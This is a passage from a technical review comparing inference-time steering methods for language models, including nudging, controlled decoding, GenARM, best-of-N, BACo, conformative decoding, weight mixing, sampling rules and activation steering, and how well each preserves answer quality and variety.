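P₂ is the distribution with the instruction, P₁ is the distribution without it, and k sets the overall strength. This is DeRa's formula with a λ of 1 + k · a, except that the two distributions come from two prompts instead of two models. GPT-4.1 scores a first attempt out of 100, and the factor *a* depends on that score. It is 0 for a perfect score and about 0.46 for a score of 50. SDA also lowers the temperature at tokens where the instruction makes a large difference.

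Xia and Deng tested eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On helpfulness, the steered models' wins minus their losses against the unsteered models averaged 61 per cent of comparisons, or about four wins for every loss if there were no ties. The paper's headline figure of 64 per cent excludes cases where the unsteered model wrote gibberish or something irrelevant.

However, all eight models were already tuned, so the results show that steering can add to tuning, but not that it can replace it. The unsteered models also received no instruction, so the main comparisons can't separate the effect of amplification from the effect of the instruction itself. GPT-4.1 both set the steering strength and judged the final answers, which may have favoured SDA.

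### Borrowing words from a small tuned model

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) introduced nudging, which lets a small tuned model step in when a large base model is uncertain. The method uses one threshold, γ, which they usually set to 0.3 or 0.4. If the base model gives its most likely token a probability of at least γ, it writes the next token. Otherwise, the small model drafts 16 tokens, and the method keeps only the first word. If the draft reaches the end of the answer, the method instead keeps all of it and stops.

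Uncertainty predicts where tuning matters. On school maths problems, Llama 2 70B gave its most likely token a probability below 0.5 at only 11 per cent of positions, but these included more than 80 per cent of those where the tuned model's token was outside the base model's top three.

In most tests, the small model supplied about 10 per cent of the tokens, mainly formatting and linking words. With stored computations, nudging Llama 2 70B took only about 15 per cent longer than running it alone. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of maths, reasoning and knowledge:

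| Family (large and small model) | Large base | Small tuned | Nudging | Large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

Fei and colleagues also compared nudging with URIAL. Nudging scored at least 10 points higher on these benchmarks, but URIAL did slightly better on everyday instructions with Llama 2 and Gemma 2.

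Part of nudging's gain comes from answer format. On a task that asks for the last letter of each word in a list, the two Gemma models scored 7 and 5 per cent separately and 86 per cent together. The tuned Llama 3 70B scored under 3 per cent on the same task because it wrote the letters as capitals. It scored 94 per cent when case was ignored.

Nudging worked less well on Llama 3, whose developers had used post-training to improve maths, coding and reasoning. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model solved 73 per cent of GSM8K problems alone. The 70-billion-parameter base model solved only 69 per cent with nudging from that smaller model, while the tuned 70-billion-parameter model solved 83 per cent. Nudging, like URIAL, mostly supplies style, which was enough to match older post-training but not newer post-training.

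The small model can also interrupt something the base model was doing well. One instruction asked for a sentence of praise in which every word began with Y. Gemma 2 27B's base model tried, with "young, youthful, and yippee", but after nudging it wrote "You are a helpful assistant."

The tests always used the most likely token, so they don't show how the rule affects variety. The rule could well reduce it, because a base model is uncertain both when tuning would change its style and when a story could go in many good directions. In both cases, nudging replaces the base model's range of options with the tuned model's choice.

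### Predicting the reward of an unfinished answer

Reward-guided decoding steers towards a measured preference instead of imitating a tuned model. The difficulty is that most reward models score complete answers, while the steering has to choose the next token. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, solve this with a value function, which predicts the final reward of an unfinished answer:

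V(x, text so far) = E[ r(x, complete answer) ]

The average is over the endings that the reference model might write. For each candidate token, the method adds the token to the text, computes the value of the result and reweights the token's probability:

new probability ∝ π_ref(token) · exp( w · V(x, text with that token) )

Suppose the reference model gives three tokens probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the tokens have values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Steering with a strength w of 2 changes the probabilities to 25, 34 and 41 per cent.

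Mudgal and colleagues describe two ways to train the value function. The first comes from an earlier method called FUDGE. The reference model writes complete answers, a reward model scores them, and the value function learns to predict each final score from every partial version of the answer. The second, CD-Q, can learn from existing answers. It trains the prediction at each token to match the average prediction one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. At the last token, it uses the actual reward.

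Unlike DeRa, the value function looks ahead, but it averages the rewards of possible endings and ignores how much they vary. Suppose every answer that starts with "Yes" gets a reward of 1, while half of those that start with "No" get 2 and half get 0. Both openings have a value of 1, so the method leaves their odds unchanged. If β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to choose either opening, the exact RLHF optimum would choose "No" 61 per cent of the time, because it would then favour the endings with a reward of 2.

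Mudgal and colleagues also apply the value function to blocks of text. The reference model generates K possible continuations of a fixed length, the method keeps the one with the highest value, and the process repeats. With the smallest PaLM 2 model, the method reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. The user can also start reading after the first block instead of waiting for several complete answers.

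### Learning a reward for each token

GenARM, from Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), trains a second language model whose log-probabilities serve as rewards. If π_r is that model, the reward for a complete answer is the sum over its tokens:

r(x, y) = Σ log π_r( token | x, earlier tokens )

Training uses ordinary preference pairs and raises this sum for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. During generation, the method combines the two models at each token:

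new probability ∝ π_ref(token) · π_r(token)^(1/β)

Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can be written as log-probabilities after subtracting a constant for each prompt. This constant affects neither the preferences between answers nor the RLHF optimum. The proof concerns complete answers, but GenARM, like DeRa, makes the probabilities add up to one at every token, so it only approximates that optimum.

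Their comparison with DPO is the closest thing to a direct test of steering against preference tuning. Both methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model and learned from the same preference data for one pass. GPT-4 then compared their answers to 300 prompts, with a limit of 128 tokens. The table includes three older methods that use a reward model for complete answers:

| Steering method | Wins against DPO | Losses against DPO | Time for 128 tokens |
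|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24% | 71% | 8 seconds |
| Transfer-Q | 31% | 64% | 131 seconds |
| CARDS | 38% | 54% | 87 seconds |
| GenARM | 48% | 45% | 7 seconds |

GenARM's lead over DPO is about nine prompts out of 300, which is well within chance, so the two methods tied. ARGS did badly because it scores partial answers with a reward model that was trained to score only complete ones.

GenARM still requires preference training for its reward model, but it can reduce the amount of training needed when a small reward model can steer a large language model. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model and used it to steer Tulu 2 SFT models of three sizes. On AlpacaEval 2, GenARM beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70 per cent of DPO's improvement without training the large model. It also beat best-of-16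 at every size.

A developer can also train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and change their weights for each user. *UniARM* (2026) extends this idea by using a single reward model for several objectives. Xu and colleagues did not measure variety, and they left maths and coding for later work. GenARM probably won't preserve variety by itself, since it aims at the same optimum as RLHF.

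### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N avoids the problem of scoring fragments by waiting until every candidate is complete. It also has a simple limit on how far it can move from the reference model. Imagine ranking all the answers that the reference model might give to a prompt from worst to best. Let u be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere, so its density is 1. The best of N samples tends to fall near the top, with a density of N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence between them is:

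∫₀¹ N · u^(N−1) · log( N · u^(N−1) ) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

This assumes that no two samples tie. As *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains, the formula is in general an upper bound. If the model gives the same answer nearly every time, for example, choosing among its samples changes almost nothing. The last column of this table gives the chance that N samples include at least one answer of a kind that the model writes 1 per cent of the time:

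| N | Maximum KL divergence (nats) | Chance of including a 1-in-100 answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92% |

Each doubling of N in best-of-N adds at most about 0.7 nats of divergence from the reference model, and reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples. Large changes are therefore impractical, which makes best-of-N similar to light tuning. Mudgal and colleagues cite evidence that it often achieves higher reward than RLHF or DPO at the same divergence.

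In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, best-of-16 beat RLHF on summaries but lost to it on all three sets of instructions. They did not investigate why. The tasks were very different, and the two sets of models had somewhat different training, so we can't tell from these results which kinds of task suit best-of-N.

Kirk and colleagues found that the model writing the candidate summaries limited best-of-16 on news articles. Best-of-16's quality fell on news by as much as the SFT model's, while the reward model probably lost little accuracy. The reward model picked the summary that people preferred 76 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 72 per cent on news, but people also agree with one another less often about news summaries. Kirk and colleagues suggest using best-of-N where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. Their example is toxicity, which may be easier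 for a model to detect than to avoid.

The study reports best-of-16's diversity across prompts but omits the measurement that matters most for variety, its diversity among repeated answers to the same prompt. Measuring that with 16 final answers for each of 500 prompts would have required generating 128,000 summaries, because best-of-16 picks each answer from 16 candidates.

In principle, best-of-N should preserve variety among equally good answers, because two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative odds if the software breaks ties at random. Best-of-N therefore avoids the collapse that GX-Chen and colleagues saw when they trained a model to choose between two numbers. But if the reward model scores familiar text higher, best-of-N will still pick familiar candidates.

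### When the best answer is missing or the score is wrong

If the SFT model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, even a perfect reward model will find a correct solution among 16 samples only 15 per cent of the time. At one success in 1,000, a 50 per cent chance would require nearly 700 samples. A small amount of tuning can make correct answers common enough to select, using much less compute than drawing more samples. If tuning raised the success rate from 1 to 10 per cent, 16 samples would include a correct solution 81 per cent of the time.

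More samples also give the reward model more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose 1 per cent of answers contain a confident falsehood that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-16 would choose such an answer 15 per cent of the time, and best-of-256 would choose one 92 per cent of the time. Raising N may therefore improve answers at first, as the model finds better candidates, and then make them worse through reward hacking, even without any training.

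One precaution is to choose N by checking the answers with people or a separate judge, because the reward model's scores don't reveal its errors. Another is to pick a candidate at random, with each one's chance proportional to exp( r / β ), instead of always taking the top one. Suppose 15 sound candidates each have a reward of 1 and a flawed one has a reward of 2. Best-of-16 always picks the flawed candidate, but random selection with a β of 1 picks it only 15 per cent of the time. With enough candidates, this procedure approaches the RLHF optimum for the same β. As with a larger β in training, the trade-off is that a candidate that deserves its high score is also picked less often.

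## Does mixing a base model with its tuned version keep both quality and variety?

Mixing the two models recovers some of the variety that tuning removes, and it usually reduces quality less than raising the tuned model's temperature does. One of the most thoroughly tested methods lets the base model write some words of an answer and the tuned model write the rest. Most of the tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nearly all of them paired the base model with a fully tuned one, so they show how steering affects variety without lighter tuning.

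### Switching between models word by word

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues first measured the gap they hoped to close between a base model and its tuned version. They sampled ten answers to each open-ended prompt in a set taken from real conversations. The Llama 3 8B base model gave 8.1 different answers out of ten, with an average reward of 1.3. Its tuned version gave only 2.6, but with an average reward of 7.6.

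The BACo method runs both models and uses a simple rule, called a router, to decide which one generates the next token. With the -P router, the base model generates it when that model is uncertain, meaning that it gives its most likely token a probability below a threshold γ. Otherwise, the tuned model generates it.

Nudging does the opposite of BACo, using a tuned model where the base model is uncertain. It is designed to improve a base model's answers, while BACo is designed for variety, and a base model is often uncertain at points where several continuations would work.

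The best router, -P-PUNC, adds a rule about punctuation and formatting. If the tuned model's top choice is a comma, a line break or something similar, the tuned model generates it. Otherwise, the uncertainty rule determines which model generates the next token. As safeguards, the tuned model always generates the first token, the models switch only between words, and an answer can end only when the tuned model's top choice is to end it.

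Suppose a user asks for a summer destination in the United States, and γ is 0.3. This invented example shows how the two models could write one sentence:

| Next word | Tuned model's top choice | Base model's highest probability | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | Visit | not checked | Tuned (first token) |
| Duluth | Yellowstone | 0.08 | Base |
| , | , | not checked | Tuned (punctuation) |
| Minnesota | Minnesota | 0.85 | Tuned |
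| , | , | not checked | Tuned (punctuation) |
| for | for | 0.25 | Base |
| its | its | 0.45 | Tuned |
| lighthouse | stunning | 0.05 | Base |
| . | . | not checked | Tuned (punctuation) |

The base model supplied the place and the reason to go there, while the tuned model kept the sentence coherent. Another run would probably name a different place, because the base model spreads its probability over many places. Raising γ to 0.5 would make the base model generate the word "its" too.

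An appendix to the paper states the combined rule more loosely. Under that version, nearly every ordinary word would come from the base model whatever the threshold, so changing γ would have little effect. The version in the main text fits better with the paper's use of γ to trade off variety and quality.

Switching between models can bring back continuations that averaging them cannot. In DeRa's mixture, a token stays rare if either model gives it a very low probability. BACo samples from the base model alone at some positions, so a token such as "Duluth" with a base probability of 3 per cent appears there 3 per cent of the time, even if tuning had almost eliminated it. The drawback is that the tuned model cannot block a bad choice at those positions.

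### How BACo compared with other methods

Wang and colleagues tested BACo on short open-ended requests from NoveltyBench, on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and on film synopses for the models to continue. They sampled ten answers per prompt and applied 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. One quality measure was a reward model's score. The other was how predictable the text was under the tuned model, which puts words from the base model at a disadvantage.

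Pairing each diversity measure with each quality measure gives 22 graphs. Varying γ for BACo, or temperature for a single model, traces a curve on each graph. The team summarised the curves with two numbers.

Coverage is the area under a method's curve after rescaling both axes to run from 0 to 1. On the quality axis, 0 is the base model's score at a temperature of 1 and 1 is the tuned model's. On the diversity axis, 0 is the tuned model's score and 1 is the best possible score. A method that gave up diversity for quality at a steady rate, from one corner of the graph to the opposite corner, would have a coverage of 0.5.

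To measure dominance, the team plotted every method's results on the same graph and kept only those that no other result beat on both quality and diversity. A method's dominance is its share of the remaining results. A method can therefore have high dominance if it is excellent at a few settings, while high coverage requires good results over a wide range.

The table gives the averages for Llama 3 8B over the three tasks:

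| Method | Coverage, all measures | Coverage, semantic | Dominance, all measures | Dominance, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.098 | 0.098 | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Tuned model | 0.186 | 0.104 | 39.0% | 29.2% |
| Nudging | 0.261 | 0.247 | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| BACo | 0.403 | 0.360 | 32.7% | 40.5% |

BACo had the highest coverage, but the tuned model had the highest overall dominance. Wang and colleagues explain that very high temperatures made the tuned model write long, poor text full of unusual word sequences, which raised its lexical scores. On the semantic measures, BACo led on both coverage and dominance.

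BACo's advantage was smaller for long stories. Its semantic coverage was 0.174, slightly below nudging's 0.194, and it supplied 24 per cent of the semantic frontier, compared with the tuned model's 41 per cent. BACo did better on two measures designed for stories. At similar quality, its stories varied more than the tuned model's in where turning points came and how emotional intensity rose and fell.

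Nudging also had higher coverage than BACo with Olmo 2 7B on NoveltyBench (0.281 versus 0.236), although BACo accounted for much more of the frontier. BACo therefore clearly outperforms sampling from either model alone, but its advantage over nudging depends on the model and the task.

### How much the switching rule matters

The base model seems to matter more than the rule for choosing between the models. Replacing the base model with a second tuned model cut coverage on NoveltyBench from 0.474 to 0.014. Choosing between the base and tuned models at random still gave coverage of 0.451, higher than the 0.415 from the uncertainty rule alone.

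Random switching did worse on measures of meaning. Its semantic coverage was 0.409, compared with 0.452 for -P-PUNC. It also contributed nothing to the frontier on semantic entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread across groups that share a meaning. Random switching makes the wording less predictable, but changing models in the middle of a stock phrase does little to produce new ideas.

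BACo also kept its advantage on tasks with checkable answers. On GSM8K, its solutions were more varied than the tuned model's at comparable accuracy. It still solved about 90 per cent of the problems at least once in ten attempts.

### What human readers preferred

Four computer science students compared BACo with the tuned Llama 3 8B on 20 prompts from NoveltyBench and 20 from WildChat. For each prompt, they saw three answers from each method. They judged BACo's set more diverse in 79 per cent of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 64 per cent on WildChat. They also rated its answers higher for quality, with averages of 4.0 out of 5 against 2.8 on NoveltyBench and 3.8 against 3.4 on WildChat.

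The tuned model was performing below its best in this test because the team had adjusted both methods until their reward model scores nearly matched, apparently by raising the tuned model's temperature. In one published example the temperature was 1.45, and two of the tuned model's three emails broke down into gibberish. The students were also told to choose the other set as more diverse if one was too garbled to judge. The votes are good evidence that BACo is a better source of variety than a very high temperature, but they provide little evidence about how its writing compares with the tuned model's at an ordinary temperature.

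The reward model had given the two methods almost equal scores, even though readers noticed a difference in quality. The automatic results may therefore understate BACo's advantage over high temperatures.

The students' agreement on diversity was fairly weak (kappa 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When they ignored style and compared only the content of the WildChat answers, BACo won 58 per cent of the time, which could easily be chance with 20 prompts.

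BACo's answers sometimes end too soon, especially when γ is high. In one case it answered a request for a joke with only "Here's one for ya." The team suggests detecting very short answers and regenerating them. BACo also took about 23 seconds per answer, compared with 10 for the tuned model alone, and needed nearly twice the memory. The team had not yet optimised it for speed.

### Mixing only the tuned model's likely words

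Peeperkorn's method is more cautious. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call it conformative decoding. It starts with the tuned model's shortlist, the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 per cent. For each token on the list, it then calculates:

new score = γ · log p_tuned(token) + (1 − γ) · log p_base(token)

Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and every token outside the shortlist gets a probability of zero. Here γ is a weight on the tuned model, unlike BACo's threshold. It has the same role as λ in DeRa, so the shortlist is the only real difference between the two methods.

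In the earlier DeRa example, the tuned model gave three continuations probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent, and the base model gave them 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The first two add up to 98 per cent in the tuned model, so the third drops off the shortlist. With γ at 0.5, the remaining two get 81 and 19 per cent, compared with 92 and 8 per cent without the base model. DeRa would have kept the third continuation at 7 per cent.

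The shortlist excludes most of the nonsense a base model can produce, but also good alternatives that tuning has made very unlikely. Peeperkorn and colleagues first tried mixing the models before making the shortlist, which increased variety more but often produced poor text.

They tested the final method on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 53 story prompts from Reddit. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt, each beginning with the first 20 tokens of a different human-written story. With γ at 0.5, stories for the same prompt became more diverse in four of the five models, by a modest but statistically significant amount. An automatic measure of how closely the stories resembled human ones stayed level or improved slightly.

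Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, as its semantic diversity did not rise and its lexical diversity fell. It had lost the least variety during tuning, so the base model may have had less to restore. No human readers judged the stories, and the team tested only one value of γ. The paper says a higher γ would add variety, but in its formula a higher γ gives the tuned model more weight, which should reduce variety.

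### Putting some of the base model's weights back

A developer can also mix the models before generation starts. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, restore the base model's weights in one block of neighbouring layers and leave the rest tuned. This produces a single ordinary model, so generation takes no more compute than with the tuned model alone.

The method chooses the block of layers with a simple test. Each candidate model has to pick a random digit or letter from a given range, such as 0 to 5. The first score is the probability the model gives to valid answers, and the second is how evenly it spreads that probability among them. The method picks the block with the most even spread among those whose validity score is at least 90 per cent of the tuned model's. For Llama 3.1 8B, it chose layers 12 to 17. The search took an hour or less on one GPU.

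Zhang, Wang and Soh then tested the restored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on other tasks. On poems, stories and jokes, semantic diversity rose by an average of 42.5 per cent, while quality, as scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell by 2.1 per cent. Averaging all the weights of the base and tuned models raised diversity by only 27.3 per cent and lowered quality by 6.0 per cent.

The models also answered questions that have many correct answers, such as naming a US national park. The number of different correct answers in 128 attempts rose by about 170 per cent on average, while the share of attempts that were correct fell by only 1.8 per cent. Counting different correct answers is close to a direct measure of effective diversity, and this result is some of the strongest evidence that mixing can keep both quality and variety. However, the answers were only a few words long, and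 mixing reduced quality most on poems and stories.

The effect depended on which layers were restored. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network changed little, and restoring them at the end made Qwen's answers much less accurate. The method has not been tested on models with more than 9 billion parameters.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) also found that some mixtures of base and tuned weights combined usefulness and variety on NoveltyBench better than either model did. In a related experiment, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* scaled the whole weight change from tuning up and down. Qwen2.5 7B had to produce answers in stated proportions, such as 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B. The error, which runs from 0 for an exact match to 1 for no overlap, was 0.20 in the base model, 0.46 in the tuned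 model and 0.52 with the change scaled up by a quarter.

### Can the tuned model do as well alone?

Users of closed models usually can't get the base model, so they have to rely on sampling settings and prompts.

#### Temperature and min-p

Raising the temperature adds variety everywhere, including places where only one token is right. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Control the Temperature* with the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They took its correct solutions to maths problems, replaced a single number with a sampled one, and let the model finish by always choosing its most likely token. In a problem about football equipment, the model had written that a pair of boots cost 20. When 30 replaced 20, the model continued with "30 - 20 = 10", which gave the wrong price for the boots and a total of 105 instead of 115.

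Errors of this kind were more common where the model was uncertain, which suggests a risk for BACo, because its rule also depends on uncertainty. A model can be uncertain because several continuations are good or because it cannot identify the correct one, and the probabilities alone do not distinguish these cases. Troshin and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's activations to recognise risky positions. Taking the most likely token at those positions and sampling elsewhere gave a better balance of accuracy and variety on three sets of maths problems, mainly at high temperatures.

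Several sampling rules limit the damage by removing unlikely tokens. Top-p keeps a shortlist like the one in conformative decoding. Min-p, which *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced, removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 40 per cent, min-p removes every token below 4 per cent. The cut-off falls when the top token is less probable, which lets in more alternatives. The paper reported that people rated min-p's output higher than top-p's for both quality and diversity.

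That finding did not hold up well. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found that the min-p paper had left out a third of the human scores, all for ordinary sampling. In 12 comparisons with the two other methods, min-p was significantly better in only one after correction for multiple tests. In a second human study by the min-p team, min-p outscored the other methods only at settings where it scored lower than at more ordinary ones. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran many tests on GSM8K and found no consistent advantage for min-p when each method was tried at the same number of settings.

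Troshin and colleagues similarly found that raising the temperature mostly produced the same combinations of accuracy and variety under min-p, top-p and several other sampling rules.

BACo's only reported test at 70 billion parameters compared it with methods including min-p and top-p on prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.2, where BACo's average reward matched min-p's. About 15 per cent of BACo's output had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8 per cent for min-p and 5 per cent for top-p. BACo's answers were therefore more varied, but most were still alike.

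#### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their theory of typicality bias, changes the request instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." Software then picks one of the five at random, weighted by the probabilities the model gave. A user who repeatedly asks for one joke may keep getting the same one, but a list has to include others.

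Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for a list of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers the model could think of. It measured coverage, the share of possible answers that the model gave. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, coverage was 93 per cent with the plain request and 78 per cent with verbalized sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92 and 89 per cent. Other versions of the prompts suggest that the form of the request explains much of the gap. When the prompts were otherwise alike, asking for probabilities changed coverage by between −6 and +6 points.

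A chat template, the layout that marks the user's and assistant's turns, can also reduce variety. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that tuned models wrote more varied stories when given plain text to continue instead of a chat template. These stories also scored higher on quality, though each already had a human-written opening to guide it.

### Knowing a distribution without being able to sample from it

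*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* helps explain why asking for a list can work when repeated sampling fails. In the paper, GPT-4o was asked to produce answers in stated proportions, one answer per call. For a target of 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, all 200 calls returned A. When asked for the distribution itself in a single call, the model gave 70 and 30 per cent.

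Eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, including prompts with examples, warnings about bias or step-by-step instructions, each gave an average error of at least 0.43 over five tasks. Asking for probabilities or a list of examples reduced the error to 0.03. Forbidding the most common answer did not help much. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52 per cent of calls.

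Temperature could not realistically fix this, since a 70/30 split would sometimes have required a setting of about 17.

The near-perfect descriptions are less impressive because the prompts had stated the proportions and the model could copy them. In a harder test based on a survey, the model had to predict how Americans had answered 100 opinion questions without seeing the results. Describing the distribution in one call gave an error of 0.22. Asking the model to answer as 100 different people gave an error of 0.46, partly because most of these simulated people gave the same answer every time. So the tuned model still had useful information about the range of opinion that repeated sampling did not reveal.

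For applications that need a separate answer from each simulated person, the team varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description. This cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36 with no extra calls. Rewording also made answers to open-ended survey questions more varied, while changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

Newer and stronger models still have this problem. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven frontier models on random choices in text and images. All seven strongly favoured certain options, and the bias was worse in the more capable and more heavily aligned models.

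### Can steering repair a collapse that training caused?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", and *PRISM* cites their work in arguing for addressing it during training. But the only change Karouzos and colleagues tested during generation was suppressing the Think models' written reasoning, which restored little variety on most tasks.

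This is good evidence that the reasoning format did not cause the collapse, and that turning it off is not a remedy. The same tuned weights produced every answer, so the experiment did not test whether mixing the base model back in would help. Karouzos and colleagues mention conformative decoding as a proposed remedy but did not test it.

Experiments with mixed models show that a loss of variety can be in the weights and still be partly reversible during generation. BACo and conformative decoding both increased variety without any new training, because the base model still has the alternatives that tuning made rare. Even a tuned model alone can recover some of them when it writes a list or describes a distribution.

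It is less certain how much of the lost variety steering can recover. ReDiPO, the retraining method described earlier, recovered more than half of it on NoveltyBench. BACo's main results on the same benchmark are areas under curves, which do not show how many different answers a user would get at a fixed level of quality. The two papers also used different Llama models, and neither compares the two methods.

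Wang and colleagues turned off reasoning in every model they tested, so their results don't show whether BACo would help the Think models that Karouzos and colleagues studied. Those models lost most of their variety when they learned to imitate two other models' reasoning. A base model might disrupt the reasoning if it wrote part of it, because it never learned the reasoning format.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a partly tuned checkpoint could work better in BACo than either the base model or the fully tuned one, but they did not test the idea.

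## What does steering a model's internal activations add?

Activation steering runs one model for every answer, while BACo and DeRa run two. It adds a stored direction to the numbers that pass between the model's layers. This can strengthen or weaken a single trait, but on tuned models a good prompt usually does this better. Only a few studies, mostly of small models, have tested whether activation steering makes answers more varied, and their results conflict.

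### Finding a direction and adding it

As a language model processes a token, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a trait such as flattery corresponds to a direction in that list. Shifting the numbers along that direction should make the text more flattering, or blunter if the shift is reversed.

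To find the direction, a developer collects some answers that flatter the user and some that don't. The model reads both sets while software records its activations at one layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives the steering vector, w:

w = average activation on flattering answers − average activation on plain answers

When the model later writes an answer, the software adds a multiple of w to the activation, h, at the same layer, and usually repeats this for every token:

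new h = h + α · w

The strength coefficient, α, sets the size and sign of the change. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and the averages were (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) for flattering answers and (0.8, 0.5, 1.4) for plain ones. The steering vector is the difference, (1.2, 0, −0.4). If the current activation is (1.0, 0.9, 1.2), an α of 1 changes it to (2.2, 0.9, 0.8), which should make the answer more flattering, and an α of −0.5 changes it to (0.4, 0.9, 1.4), which should make it less flattering. The later layers compute the logits from the changed numbers.

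The vector captures every average difference between the two sets of examples, including accidental ones. If the flattering answers were also longer, adding w would probably make new answers longer too.

The steering strength α has no common scale across models, whereas a λ of 1 in DeRa always gives the tuned model. Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, steered four tuned models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The two Llama models, tested at strengths from 1 to 4, often repeated themselves or wrote nothing at the higher strengths, but the two Gemma models remained stable at 100.

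Anthropic's persona vectors method automates the search for a direction. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it starts from a plain-language description of a trait and takes the difference in means. A negative α can suppress a trait that fine-tuning accidentally introduced. Developers can also use the vectors to monitor a model's traits. The method is attractive for the proposal to tune less and steer more because a developer could correct one unwanted trait without another round of training.

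### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, at two layers in each model and with 500 concepts per layer. The steered model had to answer an ordinary request while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one of them made the overall score zero.

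The prompting method used another language model to write an instruction for each concept. The steering methods learned from 144 examples per concept. The team used one set of requests to choose the best steering strength and tested it on another.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later tested RePS, which trains a steering vector on pairs of answers, on the same benchmark. The "preferred" answer in each pair is the one that contains the concept, so the preference is not a human judgement of quality. With a positive steering strength, training makes that answer more likely than the other. In a second mode, the method removes the part of the activation that points along the vector, and training makes the answer without the concept more likely.

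| Method | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Gemma 3, 12B | Gemma 3, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 | – | – |
| RePS steering vector | 0.720 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | – | – |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | – | – |

The Gemma 2 scores are averages over the four layers. The Gemma 3 tests used fewer concepts and allowed longer answers, so scores can be compared only within a column.

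Difference in means, the simplest method, did badly at steering even though it was among the best at detecting whether a text contained a concept. A direction that separates two kinds of text is therefore not always good for producing them.

RePS came much closer to prompting and beat it at one of the four Gemma 2 layers. Most of that progress came from better training in general rather than from the preference pairs. A supervised steering vector had scored only 0.026 in the original benchmark. When Wu, Yu and colleagues varied the steering strength during training and searched many settings, a vector trained only to imitate answers containing the concept scored about 0.65.

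Steering with sparse autoencoders also improved with better feature selection. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled forum posts to find a feature for each concept in Gemma 2 9B and chose a separate strength for each feature. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA but still fell short of prompting.

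They also point out that the comparison favours prompting, because developers had trained the models to follow instructions. A lightly tuned model would probably follow prompts less reliably, which could make steering more competitive, but none of these tests used such a model. The tests also measured how well a method inserts a topic, which is a small part of what preference tuning does.

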